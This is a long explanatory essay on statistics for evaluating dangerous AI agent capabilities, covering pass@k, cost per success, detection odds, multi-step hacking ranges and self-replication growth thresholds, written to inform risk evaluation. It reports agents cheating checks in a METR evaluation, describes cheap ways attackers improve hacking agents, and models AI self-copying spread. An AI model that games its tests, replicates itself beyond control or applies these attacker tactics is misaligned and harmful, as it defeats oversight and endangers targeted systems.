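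That conclusion relies heavily on small numbers. The article gives no run counts, but one success in 24 runs would produce a rate of 4.16%. A standard 95% confidence interval for p would then extend from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between roughly $190 and $38,000. Spending the average cost per success also doesn't guarantee one. If p = 0.01 and each run costs $1, an attacker who spends $100 has a 37% chance of no successes, and needs to spend $299 for a 95% chance of at least one.

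Irregular itself lists other reasons for caution. Because prices fall, a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, so evaluators should rerun their tests or also report the number of tokens. An attacker with better tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and one who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup may pay more. Defences on a live system can also raise the cost. In the company's tests, successful runs cost much less than the average run ($7.15 against $40.18 on the network challenge), because an agent stops when it reaches the goal, while most failed runs continue to the limit. Someone who learned to recognise hopeless runs and stop them early might pay much less than $965.

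The difference between no successes and one success is especially important under this measure, because a success has a finite expected cost whenever the success rate is above zero. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to report how much they spent on any challenge the agent never solved, since a challenge still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one the evaluator abandoned after $2.

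### Scores and spending

Cost per success applies to an attacker who keeps buying identical runs, but money can also buy longer runs or a better agent. In July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (formerly ARC Evals) published a note by Cunningham that reviews ways to describe an agent whose score depends on how much someone spends.

Cunningham starts with a curve that gives an agent's score at each level of expenditure, which can be money, tokens or time. The score can be the chance of success on a single task. For an agent that only makes independent retries, the curve is pass@k plotted against the expenditure on k runs. If each run costs $1 and succeeds with probability 0.01, spending $100 gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

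Most evaluations report one point on the curve, the score at a fixed budget. This works well if the curve soon levels off. If it is still rising, the reported score depends partly on where the evaluator chose to stop. The evaluator can instead choose a score and report the spending needed to reach it. Someone worried about attackers might want to know the price of a 50% chance of success, which is $69 in the example. The evaluator can also report how much the score rises as spending increases.

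Other measures in the note compare the agent with people. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes half the time. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human who spends the same amount. It has no finite value for an agent that beats humans at every budget. Cunningham generally avoids recommending one measure over another.

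A given budget can be used for one long run or many short ones, and the results may differ. Cunningham notes that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows its budget. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* deals with this by having pass@k limit the number of steps in each run as well as the number of runs. Step limits can vary a lot between tests. Irregular stopped its encryption challenge after 100 steps and its network challenge after 1,000.

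Cunningham also describes a scale for agents that rarely fail, the "number of nines of reliability":

nines = −log10(1 − p)

Success rates can be counted in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine means one-tenth as many failures. This scale is useful when going from 95% to 100% matters far more than going from 40% to 45%.

If one success in k independent runs is enough, the number of nines is k times the number for a single run. The agent with p = 0.3 has about 0.155 nines in one run and 1.55 in ten, which equals the 97% chance of success calculated earlier.

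For a single run, however, the changes that matter most to a patient attacker barely move the score on this scale. When p rises from 0.1% to 1%, the agent gains only about 0.004 nines, but the cost per success falls to a tenth. When p rises from 99% to 99.9%, the agent gains a whole nine, but the cost per success hardly changes.

### Brooker's objection

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, argues that people use pass@k far too often. If success means rolling one particular number on a 20-sided die, the chance of at least one success is 72% in 25 rolls (pass@25) and 99.4% in 100 rolls (pass@100). A score of 99.4% would look impressive in a report on an AI model, but each roll of the die still has only a 5% chance of success. Brooker calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" because almost anything looks good at some value of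 k, usually a fairly low one.

He is concerned with people who use agents for work. They are not satisfied when one attempt in ten succeeds, and they often need several steps in a row to go right, so he prefers pass^k for them. He accepts pass@k when tasks are simple, the results can be checked reliably and no human is involved, but thinks anyone who uses it should justify it each time.

But an attacker may be much more patient than a customer. A customer suffers from every failed booking, whereas an attacker who can retry without consequence loses only the cost of the run. Irregular makes this argument about attackers who target many systems and need only occasional success. It does not extend the argument to a skilled group with one well-guarded target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

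Both arguments can be right because they concern different users. But an evaluator who reports pass@100 still needs a reason based on the threat model to think an attacker could make 100 attempts.

A large k also hides progress. Agents with p = 0.05 and p = 0.5 both have a pass@100 above 99%, although the second needs only a tenth as many runs per success. Reporting p and the cost of a run alongside pass@k would show the difference.

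### What the formulas assume

All these formulas assume independent runs. *Cost-of-Pass* calls for using the same prompt and settings on every attempt and varying only what independence requires, such as the random choice of tokens. Runs are not independent if the agent keeps notes from earlier ones. Later attempts may then be much more likely to succeed, in which case the formula will underestimate pass@k. If a failure leads someone to repair the flaw, later attempts become less likely to succeed and the formula will overestimate pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work, and Tironi and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation of their method.

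The n in the estimates must also count separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the mistake of using n for the number of test cases applied to a single program. An evaluator of hacking agents would make a similar mistake by counting ten milestones (the separately scored steps of a long task) as ten runs.

The task and the agent have to stay the same as well. Suppose half of all networks have a flaw that an agent exploits in 60% of runs, and the other half have none. The agent's first attempt on a randomly chosen network succeeds 30% of the time, like the imaginary agent's. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts on that network succeeds is only about 50%, not 97%, because retrying doesn't help on a network without the flaw.

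The same model has a different p at different settings. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100 attempts, probably because more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who measures p at the best setting for one attempt and calculates pass@100 from it may therefore underestimate what a persistent user could achieve.

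Pass@k counts a success even if nobody could pick it out from the failures. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle choose the best of k answers. In 100 attempts at each problem, a version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers chose one program per problem without running the tests, taking the one the model gave the highest average probability per token, it was correct for only 44.5%.

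A user can usually tell whether an agent has taken over a network by checking whether the administrator's account works. But someone who asks a model for 100 laboratory procedures, of which one would work, still has to find out which one. The cost per success then has to include testing the procedures, which may cost far more than generating them.

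## When one success is enough to cause harm, and when it is not

Someone who misuses an agent with a 1% success rate will probably fail on the first attempt. If the task is to find a flaw in a program, they can run the agent again on their own copy, and nobody else will learn of the failure. If the task is to log in to a bank's network, the bank may lock the account and alert its security staff. The agent's success rate could be the same in both cases, but its occasional successes are much more dangerous in the first.

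Five features of a harm largely determine which measure an evaluator needs:

| Feature | One success may be enough if | Reliability matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The actor can start again from the same position | There is only one chance |
| Cost | Failed attempts are cheap | Each failure uses up scarce money, time or materials |
| Recognition | The actor can tell which attempt worked | Failures look like successes |
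| Detection | Nobody notices a failure | A failure alerts the defender |
| Volume | One occurrence does the damage | The damage adds up over many occurrences |

The average success rate is the right measure when each additional success adds to the harm. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 fraudulent messages. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of victims rises from 10 to 100, but the chance of at least one victim is nearly 100% at both rates. The chance of at least one success would be the right measure if all the messages went to one company and a single stolen password gave access to its whole network.

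An actor has to recognize a successful output before using it. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's outputs works, and the actor has a quick check that accepts every working output but also 5% of the others. For every 100 outputs, the check will accept the one that works and about five that don't. Those five false leads hardly matter if the next stage is a short trial on a computer, but they may end the project if it is a month of laboratory work.

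### When a failure can end the campaign

The effect of detection is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Each attempt succeeds with chance p. If an attempt fails, the defender detects it with chance d and ends the campaign. If the defender misses it, the actor tries again from the same position.

Let S be the chance that the actor eventually succeeds. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails unnoticed and the actor is back at the start, again with chance S:

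S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Eventual success if p = 1% | Eventual success if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | certain |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% |
| 100% | 1% | 30% |

If an agent has a 1% chance of success per attempt (p) and the chance of detection per attempt (d) is also about 1%, it has about an even chance of succeeding before it is detected. Even a fairly weak defence can therefore stop an unreliable agent, though the same defence does little against an agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts. A test on a network without defenders measures p but not d.

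This is only an illustration. It assumes that attempts are independent, p and d never change, the actor has unlimited time and money, detection ends the campaign for good, and nobody detects a success in time to prevent the harm. In practice, a defender who has seen several suspicious failures may watch more closely, which raises d, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts may raise p.

Detection by one victim may not stop an attacker who can target others. With p = 1% and d = 10%, an attacker who targets 100 similar networks would break into about nine on average, if the victims don't warn each other. That may be enough for a criminal who will rob any company, but a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry has only a 9% chance of getting them.

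In some threat models, an AI system has the dangerous capability only if it succeeds reliably. Gil Gekker and three colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company that builds tests of this kind, give an example in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025). They imagine a decision-maker who worries that software developers at critical infrastructure might attack it from inside. Malicious code that basic security software catches would probably do no damage there, because the operators monitor their networks. The paper therefore suggests, as one threshold, that an AI system can produce code that moves through the network and has a high probability of escaping detection by standard security software. A single undetected run would not be enough to show that the probability is high.

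### Cheap improvement between attempts

An actor can also use an agent's failures to build a better agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studies how much an attacker could gain this way on a small budget. The paper distinguishes two kinds of target. A "non-stateful" target can be reset or exists in identical copies, like a program on the attacker's own computer. A "stateful" target keeps the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several failures.

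They allow unlimited retries on the first kind and a single attempt on the second. These cases are d = 0 and d = 100% in the formula above. Many real targets are probably in between.

The researchers tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. With one attempt per puzzle and at most 20 rounds of interaction, the basic agent had a success rate of 0.58. The researchers then gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on one H100, a chip used to train and run AI models, which would cost less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside help. On targets that allow retries, this budget was enough to raise the success rate from 0.58 to above 0.8, a relative increase of more than 40%.

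Simple retries and letting the agent work for more rounds both helped, with diminishing returns. The most effective method was to have the model read its last failed attempt and add advice to the prompt before trying again. This required only one extra step of text generation per attempt. Because pass@k assumes identical attempts, it can understate what an attacker who revises the prompt this way could do with k attempts.

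Hacking suits repeated attempts because attackers usually learn at once whether they have succeeded. Wei notes in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that ransomware alone brings in more than $1 billion a year, so paying for more attempts can make financial sense.

The 40% figure compares one attempt at each puzzle with several, so it does not show a gain in reliability. That comparison is right for an attacker who can retry freely, but it would mislead someone defending a login page that limits retries. The study is good evidence that small budgets matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter for current agents, because the puzzles were easy and the model is now old.

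In another experiment, the researchers did change the agent's reliability by retraining the model on 33 of its own successful runs on separate practice puzzles. Five passes over these runs improved its results on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. Ten passes gave a higher single-attempt score on the practice puzzles, but made the model's attempts more alike and lowered its pass@k for larger k. An attacker might prefer the more consistent version if they had one chance and the more varied version if they had many.

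When a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, by retraining it or redesigning its scaffold. This tends to take more resources, because the attacker needs realistic practice tasks and has to test many versions of the agent. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing these targets separately from those that allow repeated attempts. They also ask evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

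### From single steps to a whole attack

Many harms require a long series of steps, and an agent that is good at every step may still rarely reach the end. If each step succeeds independently with probability s and any failure ends the run, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability s^n. With 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated attack, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each step completes about 3% of runs, and one with a 99% chance completes about 72%.

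Small differences in the success rate per step thus become large differences in how often the whole attack succeeds. At 97% per step, the agent would complete only 38% of runs. An evaluator who tests steps separately and can't tell 97% from 99% can't tell whether the whole attack usually fails or usually succeeds.

These figures rise considerably if the agent can recover from errors. Suppose an agent with a 90% chance of success per step can repeat a failed step once, with the same chance of success. The step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. With two repeats, it rises to 97%.

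Repeating a failed step also takes far fewer attempts than starting again. An agent that must return to the beginning after every error will attempt about 281 steps on average before it completes all 32. If it can repeat just the failed step as often as necessary, it will attempt about 36.

The defender may limit this advantage by detecting failed steps. The detection formula also applies to single steps, with s in place of p. If one failed step in ten leads to detection, an agent with s = 90% that can retry until it is detected completes about 70% of 32-step attacks. If half of failed steps do, it completes about 18%.

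An agent also can't recover from an error it doesn't notice or can't undo. In the Princeton experiments, the agent often repeated the same command without making progress, so allowing it more rounds had a limited effect. Tests therefore need to measure recovery separately, by recording how often the agent notices a mistake and how often it then finds another way.

Assuming that steps are independent can also be misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps on half of all networks and 81% on the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 90%, but if it can't recover from failed steps, it completes about 36% of attacks instead of 3%, nearly all of them on the easier networks.

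### Self-copying as growth

An agent that copies itself onto another computer may start a process that continues without it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts a copy only if it runs separately and has the same functions as the original, because such a copy could copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures the risk by how often an agent completes the whole sequence, from noticing that a system is overloaded to setting up a working copy. This success rate does not measure whether the copies would spread.

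Let m be the average number of further copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If copies act independently, their numbers form a branching process. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied such processes in the 1870s to find out how often family names die out. A line of descent always dies out if m is 1 or less, unless every copy makes exactly one more. If m is above 1, the line has some chance of continuing indefinitely.

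To calculate that chance, suppose the number of copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. The line dies out if the lines of all its first copies die out. If u is the chance of this, then

u = e^(−m(1 − u))

For m = 1.2, u is about 0.69, so the line survives about 31% of the time. For m = 0.8, the only solution between 0 and 1 is u = 1, so the line always dies out, after an average of five agents including the first.

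Small differences in success rate therefore matter. Suppose each agent gets ten attempts to copy itself before someone shuts it down, and each success adds one copy. An agent with a 12% success rate has an m of 1.2, and one with an 8% success rate has an m of 0.8. Both fail most of the time, and either could easily succeed once in a test, but only the first can spread indefinitely. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but gets only one attempt has an m of 0.9, so its line dies out.

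An escape that dies out doesn't prove that m is below 1, because about 69% of lines with m = 1.2 also die out. If ten such agents each started a separate line, the chance that at least one line would survive is about 98%.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach the same dividing line with a model from ecology. In each interval of time, every agent makes one attempt to add others. The attempt succeeds with chance q and then adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of the existing agents are lost. The population grows if

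q > μ/κ

If a tenth of the agents are lost in each interval and each success adds two agents, the threshold is a 5% success rate, or 19 failures in every 20 attempts. Because the equation tracks averages, it leaves out the chance that a small population above the threshold dies out through bad luck.

Crawley and Tanaka are mainly concerned with agents that work together. If a larger group is more likely to succeed at a joint attempt, there can be a critical population size above which groups grow and below which they shrink, even though no individual agent has improved. Testers who study only one or a few agents could then see the population decline and miss the danger. Crawley and Tanaka propose testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and estimating the critical size for each new generation of models.

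They describe this as a toy theory that does not aim to make precise predictions. It assumes, for example, that the agents never run short of computers to run on and that larger groups are no easier to detect. Relaxing either assumption could slow or stop the growth.

Tests of self-copying should also include losses, because m depends on them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a newer edition of the earlier report, adds a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down running services. This test comes closer to measuring whether copies appear faster than they disappear.

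### Five kinds of harm

Searching for vulnerabilities is the clearest case in which one success is enough. The attacker works on a private copy of the software, so failed attempts do little to set the attacker back and go unnoticed, and running the program usually shows whether a suspected flaw is real. The attacker can then exploit the flaw in every system that has it until someone repairs it, though defenders can run the same search and may find it first. The evaluator should report the chance of at least one discovery within a realistic budget, or the cost per success.

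To assess intrusion into a live network, the evaluator needs to know the agent's chance of reaching the goal before it is detected, which depends on the defences as well as the agent. If the attacker will accept any victim, the evaluator can multiply this chance by the number of targets. If the attacker has one target, reliability and stealth matter much more, and a single success on an undefended network is weak evidence of danger.

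Laboratory work by novices is nearly the opposite of vulnerability search, because an attempt may take weeks and use up materials, and a novice may not know whether it worked or which step went wrong. Evaluators should therefore measure how reliably the agent helps people through the whole chain of steps, including recovery from mistakes. The best measure is the share of novices who succeed with the agent's help compared with the share who succeed without it. Even a low share could be serious if the harm is catastrophic and many people try. For example, if 1,000 people each had a 1% chance, about ten would succeed.

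For mass persuasion, the evaluator needs to know the average effect per person and the number of people reached. One person changing their mind after talking to an agent is hardly evidence, because some people would have done so anyway, so the test needs a comparison group. If an agent causes one person in 1,000 to change their mind, reaching a million people would change about 1,000 minds. One success can still be enough to cause harm if the target is a particular person, such as an employee with access to a sensitive system.

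The volume of attacks may depend on more than the agent, as the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that language models had been able to write convincing phishing emails for some time without an obvious surge in attacks. The FBI's complaint centre reported no notable increase in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave out free web addresses. This suggests that something other than writing emails limited the number of attacks. However, the figures are old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals might have been slow to adopt the new tools.

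In automated AI research, the right measure depends on how easy the results are to check. If an agent is looking for a faster version of a piece of code, a computer can test every attempt and keep the best one, so rare successes are valuable and everyone can reuse them. If people have to check the work, failures take up their time. Suppose a successful task saves a researcher eight hours, but checking any attempt takes two. An agent that succeeds half the time saves two hours per attempt on average, one that succeeds a quarter of the time saves nothing, and one that succeeds less often wastes time. To tell whether agents are speeding up research as a whole, an evaluator therefore needs to know the average time saved per attempt after subtracting the time spent checking.

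### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

A quantitative risk model combines the agent's reliability with the number of attempts that people make. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out such a method for SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk. In its simplest form:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

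If a hypothetical 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the expected total would be 20 successful attacks a year. The agent can increase that total by making each attempt more likely to succeed, by making attempts cheaper, or by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried.

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on a chain of steps. If all the steps are necessary, the model multiplies their probabilities. If there are several independent routes to the goal, it calculates the chance that at least one works, as pass@k does. Two routes that each succeed 3% of the time give a combined chance of about 6%.

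The method uses expert judgement to link these steps to AI benchmarks. Experts look at a benchmark task and imagine that it is the hardest one a model can solve. Murray and colleagues define this to mean that the model solves the task more than nine times out of ten, can also solve easier tasks, and mostly fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a particular step of a real attack.

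Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had earlier tried this out on a single step, the development and deployment of malware against a large company. They used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in 330. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI:

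| Model available to the criminals | Estimated chance of completing the step |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Leading models of early 2025 | 30–35% |
| A model that can solve all of Cybench | 40–65% |

If nothing else changed, an increase from 25% to 50% in this one step would double the number of successful attacks. But there is limited evidence for these figures. Seven experts answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question, and the remaining experts still disagreed widely.

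In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They used human experts for one of the nine and language models in place of experts for the other eight. In seven of the nine, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI models of the time than without AI. No single factor explained the increase. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

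The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about the chance that a step succeeds. This makes the danger of an unreliable agent harder to judge, because it depends heavily on how many attempts people will make.

The nine-in-ten rule also leaves out tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. A model that solves a task in 30% of runs has not mastered it by this definition, although an attacker who can retry would solve it almost every time. The experts may allow for this when they imagine what else such a model could do, but the benchmark result doesn't include these less reliable successes. For steps that an attacker can repeat unnoticed, it would make more sense to ask about the hardest task the model solves within a realistic number of attempts.

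Checking whether a model meets the rule's standard also takes many runs. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has an 11% chance of solving it ten times out of ten, so a perfect record over ten runs is not strong evidence that a model meets the standard.

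## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Ordinary office tasks are convenient for measuring the gap between occasional and reliable success because the runs are short, a program can check the results, and researchers don't have to build a simulated company network first.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 such tasks. An agent might have to refund part of an order, move a hotel booking, update a car insurance claim or give a bank employee access to an application. It talks to a simulated customer or colleague, who withholds some facts until the agent asks, and it has to follow a written company policy. A program then inspects the database, and the run succeeds only if the agent made every required change and changed nothing else.

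The researchers tested 18 models with 20 runs per task, resetting the database each time. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), succeeded in 57.37% of runs. It solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs (pass@20), but only 17.60% of them every time (pass^20). It therefore had mixed results on about three-quarters of the tasks, and succeeded in roughly half of its runs on those. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, had a similar gap, solving 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% every time.

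Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. Its average success rate of 66.50% was only nine points above Kimi-K3's, but it solved nearly three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. On the tasks it didn't solve every time, it succeeded in about 36% of runs. An insurer that wants claims handled without supervision would have good reason to pay for the more dependable model. Someone who could retry freely would gain much less from it, because Kimi-K3 already solved almost every task at least once.

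Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. On average, about 80% involved trouble with tools, such as a failed lookup or a rejected command from which the agent never recovered. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the command had worked. In another 10%, the agent made a wrong change that the database accepted. Many failed runs ended in an orderly way after valid changes, so a user who read only the agent's closing message could easily mistake them for successes.

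The type of business mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.62% of runs on retail tasks and in 8.30% on car insurance.

### Consistent failure is also consistent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from success. They work at Princeton, and they tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The procedure had four main parts:

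1. Run each task five times with the same instructions, at temperature 0 if the model allows it.
2. Have another model reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, and run those versions.
3. Make the agent's tools fail on purpose, with a probability of 0.2.
4. Rename data fields and change formats, such as the way dates are written.

Most of the agents coped well with failing tools and altered formats. Many had more trouble with reworded instructions, although the newest models were generally a little better. This weakness may hardly hinder an attacker who can try several wordings, but an evaluator who tests only one may miss something the agent can do.

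When agents repeated a task under identical conditions, those that could solve it often failed to do so consistently. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

Their score for consistency of outcome is

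outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task it always solves, and also on a task it never solves. It scores close to 0 on a task it solves about half the time.

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a consistency score that does not depend on ability, and they mostly succeeded. On dangerous tasks, however, the score can fall as an agent becomes far more useful to an attacker. If the agent's success rate on a break-in rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Their main finding, that 24 months of progress brought only small gains in reliability, therefore gives little reassurance about misuse. The overall reliability score behind this finding also includes robustness to changes and how well the agents' stated confidence matches their results.

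In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, found clearer progress with a different definition. They also ran each task five times, and they counted a task as within a model's "reach" if at least two runs succeeded, to exclude lucky one-off successes. They defined "reliability" as the share of runs that succeeded on the tasks within reach. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included 71 hacking puzzles, and better reliability on all but one, a set of medical questions.

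Requiring two successes in five runs is a compromise between counting any success and demanding consistency. It excludes most flukes, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per run meets the rule only 8% of the time. But an agent with a 30% chance meets it only 47% of the time, so the rule would exclude about half of the tasks with that success rate, even though someone who could retry freely would easily get the agent to solve them.

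### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon combines results from tasks of very different lengths. People with the relevant skills do the tasks first, or experts estimate how long they would take. METR then runs the agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task of that length, and h and b are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

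To find the 80% horizon, set p(t) to 0.8. This gives (t/h)^b = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

If b is 2, the 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon. If b is 0.5, it is one-sixteenth.

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on its older set of tasks. The first is almost eleven times the second, which gives a b of about 0.58, so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The agent fails a fair number of tasks that take a person half an hour, but still solves some that take a person most of a day. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, a ratio of at least five.

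A newspaper could report either figure for Opus 4.5 as the length of task the model "can" do. The 50% figure is closer to what an attacker with a few retries could expect, and the 80% figure is closer to what an employer would want, though an employer may want a much higher success rate. The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That is probably an artefact of extending the curve too far, but it shows that we can infer little from a horizon at one success rate about the horizon at a much stricter one.

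Even the 80% horizon doesn't measure how consistently an agent succeeds at a single task. Like any average over tasks, it can't distinguish an agent that sometimes fails at every task from one that always fails at the same few.

AISI uses the same idea for hacking, with an 80% threshold. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

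The test was also almost too easy for those two models. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. If a model never fails, its success rate doesn't drop to 80% at any task length, so the tasks can't be used to measure its horizon. AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens partly to keep the horizons measurable, and accepts that this understates what the models can do.

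### One agent, several success rates

Time horizons depend on what counts as a success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

An imaginary example shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at a task. In four it does the work properly, in three it passes the automatic check by a trick, and in three it fails. There are at least three reasonable ways to count:

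| Treatment of the three runs with cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 in 10, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 4 in 7, or 57% |
| Count them as successes | 7 in 10, or 70% |

Whether the agent meets a threshold of one half depends on the row, and none of the three ways of counting cheating is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would not have solved the task honestly. Leaving those runs out assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the others. Counting them as successes measures skill at passing the check, which may not be the skill the evaluator wanted to test.

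More runs would not help here. They would give a more precise estimate of each rate without showing which one to use.

### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step simulated attack, The Last Ones, takes place on a network of about 20 computers in four sections. According to The Decoder, the agent starts with no credentials and must find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database.

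In April 2026, AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on the attack ten times, allowing up to 100 million tokens per run. The model finished the attack in three runs and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The average number of steps and the number of full completions can give different impressions. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. A model that stopped at step 22 in every run would have had the same average as Mythos Preview without ever reaching the database. Counting steps is still useful because every run adds some information, even if none finishes, and the count can reveal progress long before the first full success. But estimating how often a model takes over the network requires counting full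 completions.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to conclude that the model had become twice as reliable.

A 95% exact interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, the probability of three or more successes is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the probability of three or fewer is 2.5%. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

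The intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap alone does not establish whether two results differ. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. It assumes that both versions have the same chance of success, so the nine successes are distributed at random among two groups of ten runs. Under that assumption, the split would be at least as uneven as six and three about 37% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant.

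This does not show that the versions are equally good either. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a significant result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that price, 80 runs would cost about $6,800, which is small compared with the cost of building the test.

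There are other reasons to think the newer version was stronger. It finished AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, in three runs out of ten. The earlier version had never finished it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one, and attributes some of the disagreement about the model's hacking skills to people testing different versions. It would be a mistake to add the runs together and report nine successes in 20, because the combined rate might not be accurate for either version.

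The results for GPT-5.5 also changed. The Decoder first reported two completions of The Last Ones in ten runs, and AISI reported three in ten in May. A difference of one run means little with samples this small.

### Twelve runs out of twelve

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The agent has to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network.

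In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Model | Simulated network | Successes | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version of the test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
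| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
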